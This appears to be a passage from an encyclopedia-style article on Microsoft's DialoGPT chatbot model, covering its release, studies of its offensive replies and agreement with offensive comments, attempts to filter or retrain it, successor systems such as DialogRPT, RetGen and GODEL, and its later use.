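Researchers now treat release as a range of options. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the GPT-2 release, described six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. DialoGPT fits two of these levels, because its weights were downloadable while its demonstration was a hosted system open only to invited users.

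*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes whether a developer makes a component available, which it calls release, from whether people can use it, which it calls access. Access depends on the computing resources and technical skill needed to run the system, and on how useful the system is for people's purposes. Microsoft released DialoGPT's weights in November 2019, but people who couldn't write a decoder couldn't use them until the notebooks and Hugging Face's ten lines of code were available.

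## Offensive replies, later use and replacement

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft warned that DialoGPT's replies might show "a propensity to express agreement with propositions that are unethical, biased or offensive", or might disagree with decent statements. They also expected the output to reflect gender bias and other historical biases in the data. Once people could run the model, tests confirmed that it tends to agree with offensive comments, although most of its offensive replies were insults in their own right.

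### Agreement with offensive comments

The most detailed test is in *Just Say No*, by Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021). They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019 and had both the 345M DialoGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, write the next reply to each thread. They called the resulting dataset ToxiChat.

The researchers drew half of the threads at random. For the other half, they used a classifier to find threads whose last comment was probably offensive. Half of each group came from subreddits known for toxic content. The threads are therefore much nastier than ordinary conversation, and the replies presumably are too.

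Five crowd workers read each thread. They marked a comment as offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful toward a person or group, even unintentionally, and noted whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five workers labeled it that way. Workers often differed, but on 40 threads their combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator.

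Forty-two percent of human replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13 percent of replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with offensive comments unless they agree with them. Suppose 100 people read an insult, and 10 of them like it. If 4 of those 10 reply, and only 6 of the other 90 do, then 40 percent of the replies agree with an insult that 90 percent of the readers disliked. The replies used to train a model would include nothing from the 84 people who disliked the insult but didn't reply.

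DialoGPT showed the same tendency, but more weakly. It was nearly twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Of its 2,000 replies, 179 were offensive, while 389 of GPT-3's were. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context, compared with an eighth of GPT-3's.

DialoGPT can also give toxic replies to harmless messages. In one test in *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), it gave toxic replies to 8.27 percent of the harmless questions. That figure applies to the test questions and is not a rate for everyday use.

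### Why a blocklist misses them

A blocklist that checks only replies can't remove "I agree" after a racist remark without also removing it after a bread recipe. Deleting all such replies would have cut a lot of harmless conversation from Microsoft's training data.

Checking the earlier message against the same list would help only when that message contained a listed phrase, and many hateful comments don't. In ToxiChat, a word list also missed almost all of DialoGPT's own offensive replies. Baheti and colleagues checked the offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns, and found a match in only 3.35 percent of DialoGPT's, or about 6 of the 179, compared with 40 percent of GPT-3's and 66 percent of Reddit users'.

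Microsoft's filter seems to have helped, since DialoGPT rarely swore. But a second blocklist, applied to the model's replies, would have caught almost none of the remaining offensive ones.

An alternative is a classifier that reads the whole conversation. Baheti and colleagues built one by fine-tuning DialoGPT itself. It detected offensive comments better than a classifier that was based on BERT, a Google language model, and read each comment alone. They compared the two by F1 score, which combines the share of offensive comments that a classifier finds with the share of the comments it flags that are offensive. A perfect score is 1. The DialoGPT classifier scored 0.69, or 0.71 with extra training data, and the BERT classifier scored 0.61.

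However, the best classifier scored only 0.49 on replies written by DialoGPT. A filter would get that score if it missed about half of the offensive replies and about half of the replies it flagged were not offensive. This suggests how hard it would have been to build the controlled decoder that Microsoft had promised.

### Retraining the model to behave better

Baheti and colleagues also tried to change what the model writes. They used their classifiers to label replies in 5 million Reddit threads and kept about 250,000 threads with confident labels for each experiment. They fine-tuned one version of the 345M DialoGPT only on replies labeled inoffensive and neutral toward the previous comment. They fine-tuned another on all kinds of replies, each preceded by a special token for its type, and then supplied the "safe" and "neutral" tokens when generating.

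Two annotators judged the results on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and a third settled disagreements. They also judged Blender, Facebook's larger chatbot, which had additional training on polite conversations.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies agreeing with the last comment | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT, trained on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 77.2% |
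| DialoGPT, with control tokens | 22.8% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 91.2% |

Selective training worked best, cutting offensive replies by 29 percent and agreement by 19 percent. With only 250 threads, though, the fall in agreement, from 53 replies to 43, could easily be chance. The fall in offensive replies, from 65 to 46, is about two standard errors and more convincing.

Friendly replies often express agreement, so a chatbot can be polite and still agree with a bigot. Blender was the least offensive of the four but agreed the most, often opening with phrases like "I know right?" In an automatic test on 500 threads, training DialoGPT on safe replies, whether or not they expressed agreement, cut offensive replies from 29.6 to 16.0 percent but raised agreement from 13.8 to 18.4 percent.

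Ideally the model would object to insults, but the researchers could confidently label only about 10,000 replies in their 5 million threads as disagreeing. That was too little to learn from, so they discarded those replies and aimed for neutrality. Even the best version of the model disagreed with 8.4 percent of the offensive comments.

### DialogRPT and RetGen

Microsoft's follow-up work mostly addressed other weaknesses. To build DialogRPT, the 2020 reranker based on Reddit feedback, Gao and colleagues started from the weights of the 345M DialoGPT and trained separate versions to predict upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the conversation that follows.

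Raw counts would have been misleading, because early comments and comments in busy subreddits get more attention whatever their quality. The researchers therefore compared only pairs of replies to the same comment, written within an hour of each other and with clearly different feedback. For a conversation $c$ and a reply $r$, the model computes a number $h(c,r)$. The probability that the first of two replies gets more feedback is then

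$$\frac{e^{h(c,r_1)}}{e^{h(c,r_1)} + e^{h(c,r_2)}}$$

Training raises this probability for whichever reply did better. To score a single reply, the program converts $h$ into a value between 0 and 1. After the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), "Me too!" gets an upvote score of 0.171, and a reply offering a free textbook gets 0.612. Under the formula, these scores give the textbook reply an 88 percent chance of getting more upvotes than "Me too!" A question about how NLP works scores highest for starting a long conversation.

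On held-out Reddit data, DialogRPT picked the reply with more upvotes 68 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the backward score used in MMI reranking. Gao and colleagues also showed people 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which they would rather send or receive. The backward score picked the preferred reply 55 percent of the time, and DialogRPT's three predictions combined picked it 63 percent of the time. Adding a model trained to recognize human-like replies raised this to 79 percent, so much of the improvement over the backward score came from rejecting replies that looked artificial.

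None of these tests measured offensiveness. Readers in a hostile subreddit may well upvote insults, so the ranker is a poor substitute for a toxicity filter.

DialoGPT's facts come from its training data, which did not include the winner of the 2018 World Cup. *RetGen* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, June 2021) addresses this gap by adding a retriever, a program that looks up relevant passages in 5.7 million Wikipedia entries from December 2018. A generator that starts from GPT-2's or DialoGPT's weights then writes the reply with those passages as additional context.

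For a message $S$, a reply $T$ and retrieved documents $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the system computes

$$p(T \mid S) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z_k \mid S)\, p(T \mid S, z_k)$$

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a document is, and the second is the probability of the reply given that document. The system does the same averaging for each token when it writes a reply. Suppose it retrieves one entry on the 2018 tournament, with a weight of 0.8, and one on German football, with a weight of 0.2. If "France" has a probability of 0.9 given the first entry and 0.1 given the second, its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

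The researchers trained the retriever and generator together. Training raised a document's relevance score if that document made the actual human reply more probable than the other retrieved documents did on average, so the retriever could learn which documents were useful without anyone labeling them.

### GODEL, the official replacement

GODEL (Grounded Open Dialogue Language Model) goes further in the same direction. Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) designed it for conversations in which the user wants a task done or a question answered. Its input is the conversation so far and a text with outside information, such as a web page or the result of a database search. If a user asks for an expensive Chinese restaurant in downtown Bellevue, another program looks up the options, and GODEL turns the result into a reply.

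The researchers trained GODEL in three phases. The first was general training on web text, for which they mostly relied on existing models. The two smaller versions start from Google's text model T5. The second phase used DialoGPT's 147 million Reddit dialogues. In the third, the researchers trained GODEL to use outside information. The training data for this phase came from several existing datasets and included questions paired with passages found by the search engine Bing.

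Peng and colleagues compared models by fine-tuning each on only 50 dialogues for each of four tasks. Two tasks were conversations based on supplied facts, one was booking travel and restaurants, and one was answering questions about a passage. They then measured the overlap between generated and reference replies, using an F1 score out of 100. GODEL, with 770M parameters, scored 45.82, and DialoGPT, with 762M, scored 23.28.

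That is a large difference, but T5 alone scored 44.47, so most of GODEL's lead over DialoGPT came from the model it started from. In an experiment with the smaller GODEL, T5 of the same size scored 34.75. Adding the Reddit dialogues used to train DialoGPT lowered the score on these tasks to 31.92, probably because they taught the model to chat without using any supplied facts. Adding the third phase then raised the score to 42.80.

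Human judges compared GODEL only with T5. They found GODEL's reply more useful in 48 percent of cases and T5's in 30 percent, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred GODEL on safety, by 27 percent to 17. Peng and colleagues still cautioned that GODEL might produce harmful replies, because the Reddit data still contained bias expressed without overtly offensive words. They released a model and did not withhold the decoder this time, but licensing terms prevented them from publishing their largest version, built on GPT-3.

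Microsoft states on DialoGPT's repository page that GODEL has superseded and outperforms it. The company "highly" recommends switching to GODEL unless a user needs DialoGPT to reproduce earlier results. This is good advice for anyone building a bot that has to look things up, but the GODEL paper does not directly compare the two models on casual conversation, which is what DialoGPT was made for.

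### Who still uses DialoGPT

Researchers still use DialoGPT as a point of comparison. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) includes a fine-tuned DialoGPT among the baselines in its study of counterspeech, the polite, factual replies to hate speech that Baheti and colleagues had rarely found on Reddit. Nath and colleagues' system first identifies the kind of hate speech, such as a false claim or a stereotype, then searches the web for evidence if that would help. They found that earlier systems, including DialoGPT, often produced replies that ignored the context.

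Another example is *Pseudo-Siamese Network for Planning in Target-Oriented Proactive Dialogues* (2026), which studies systems that steer a conversation toward a chosen topic. Its baselines include GPT-2, a Chinese counterpart of DialoGPT, and two versions of Meta's newer LLaMA-3. In such papers DialoGPT represents an older generation of models, so beating it is weak evidence of how a system compares with the best available.

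Hobbyists have used DialoGPT to make chatbots with a particular personality. Between December 2022 and May 2023, one Hugging Face user published four versions of the medium model named Ruby, Kirby, Dante and Jaiden, apparently after characters. DenTRM seems to have fine-tuned *giftcard-chatbot* on at most 12 examples, since its training log shows three steps per pass through the data with four examples per step. The chatbot had four downloads in a month.

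DialoGPT also suits beginners, because it fits on a single graphics card and its Hugging Face page has a short sample script that lets a user chat with the model for five turns. Microsoft's repository links to a video walkthrough and a tutorial on fine-tuning the model into a custom bot.

In August 2026, that page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT large*, showed 2,002 downloads over the previous month. It still described DialoGPT as state of the art, and it included neither the warning about toxic replies nor the advice to switch to GODEL. The medium model, which the hobby bots above are built on, had 353 likes in February 2025, according to its Hugging Face page.

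Microsoft's model catalog for cloud customers still listed DialoGPT-large in May 2026. Its entry for DialoGPT-small includes results on general benchmarks newer than the model. The small model scored 25.8 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and 0 on a set of grade-school math problems. DialoGPT was not trained to take exams, but the results show how far it is from a general-purpose assistant.

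### Rebuilding the training data

The training data are harder to get than the weights. Microsoft's script for rebuilding the dataset downloads the Reddit dumps from Pushshift, an independent archive. Changes to Pushshift's server broke the script, and Microsoft repaired it in July 2022. At that time, a rebuild took about 10 hours with eight parallel processes and needed 800 gigabytes of temporary disk space.

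Reddit tightened its data terms in 2023 and restricted Pushshift's access, so the original download instructions may no longer work. Anyone who already has the dumps for 2005 to 2017 could in principle still run the extraction code on them, but Reddit's current terms may not allow that use.

Researchers would need the original data to test whether a better filter than the blocklist would have made DialoGPT less offensive, because they would have to remove dialogues from the data and train again from GPT-2's weights. Running or fine-tuning the model doesn't require it.
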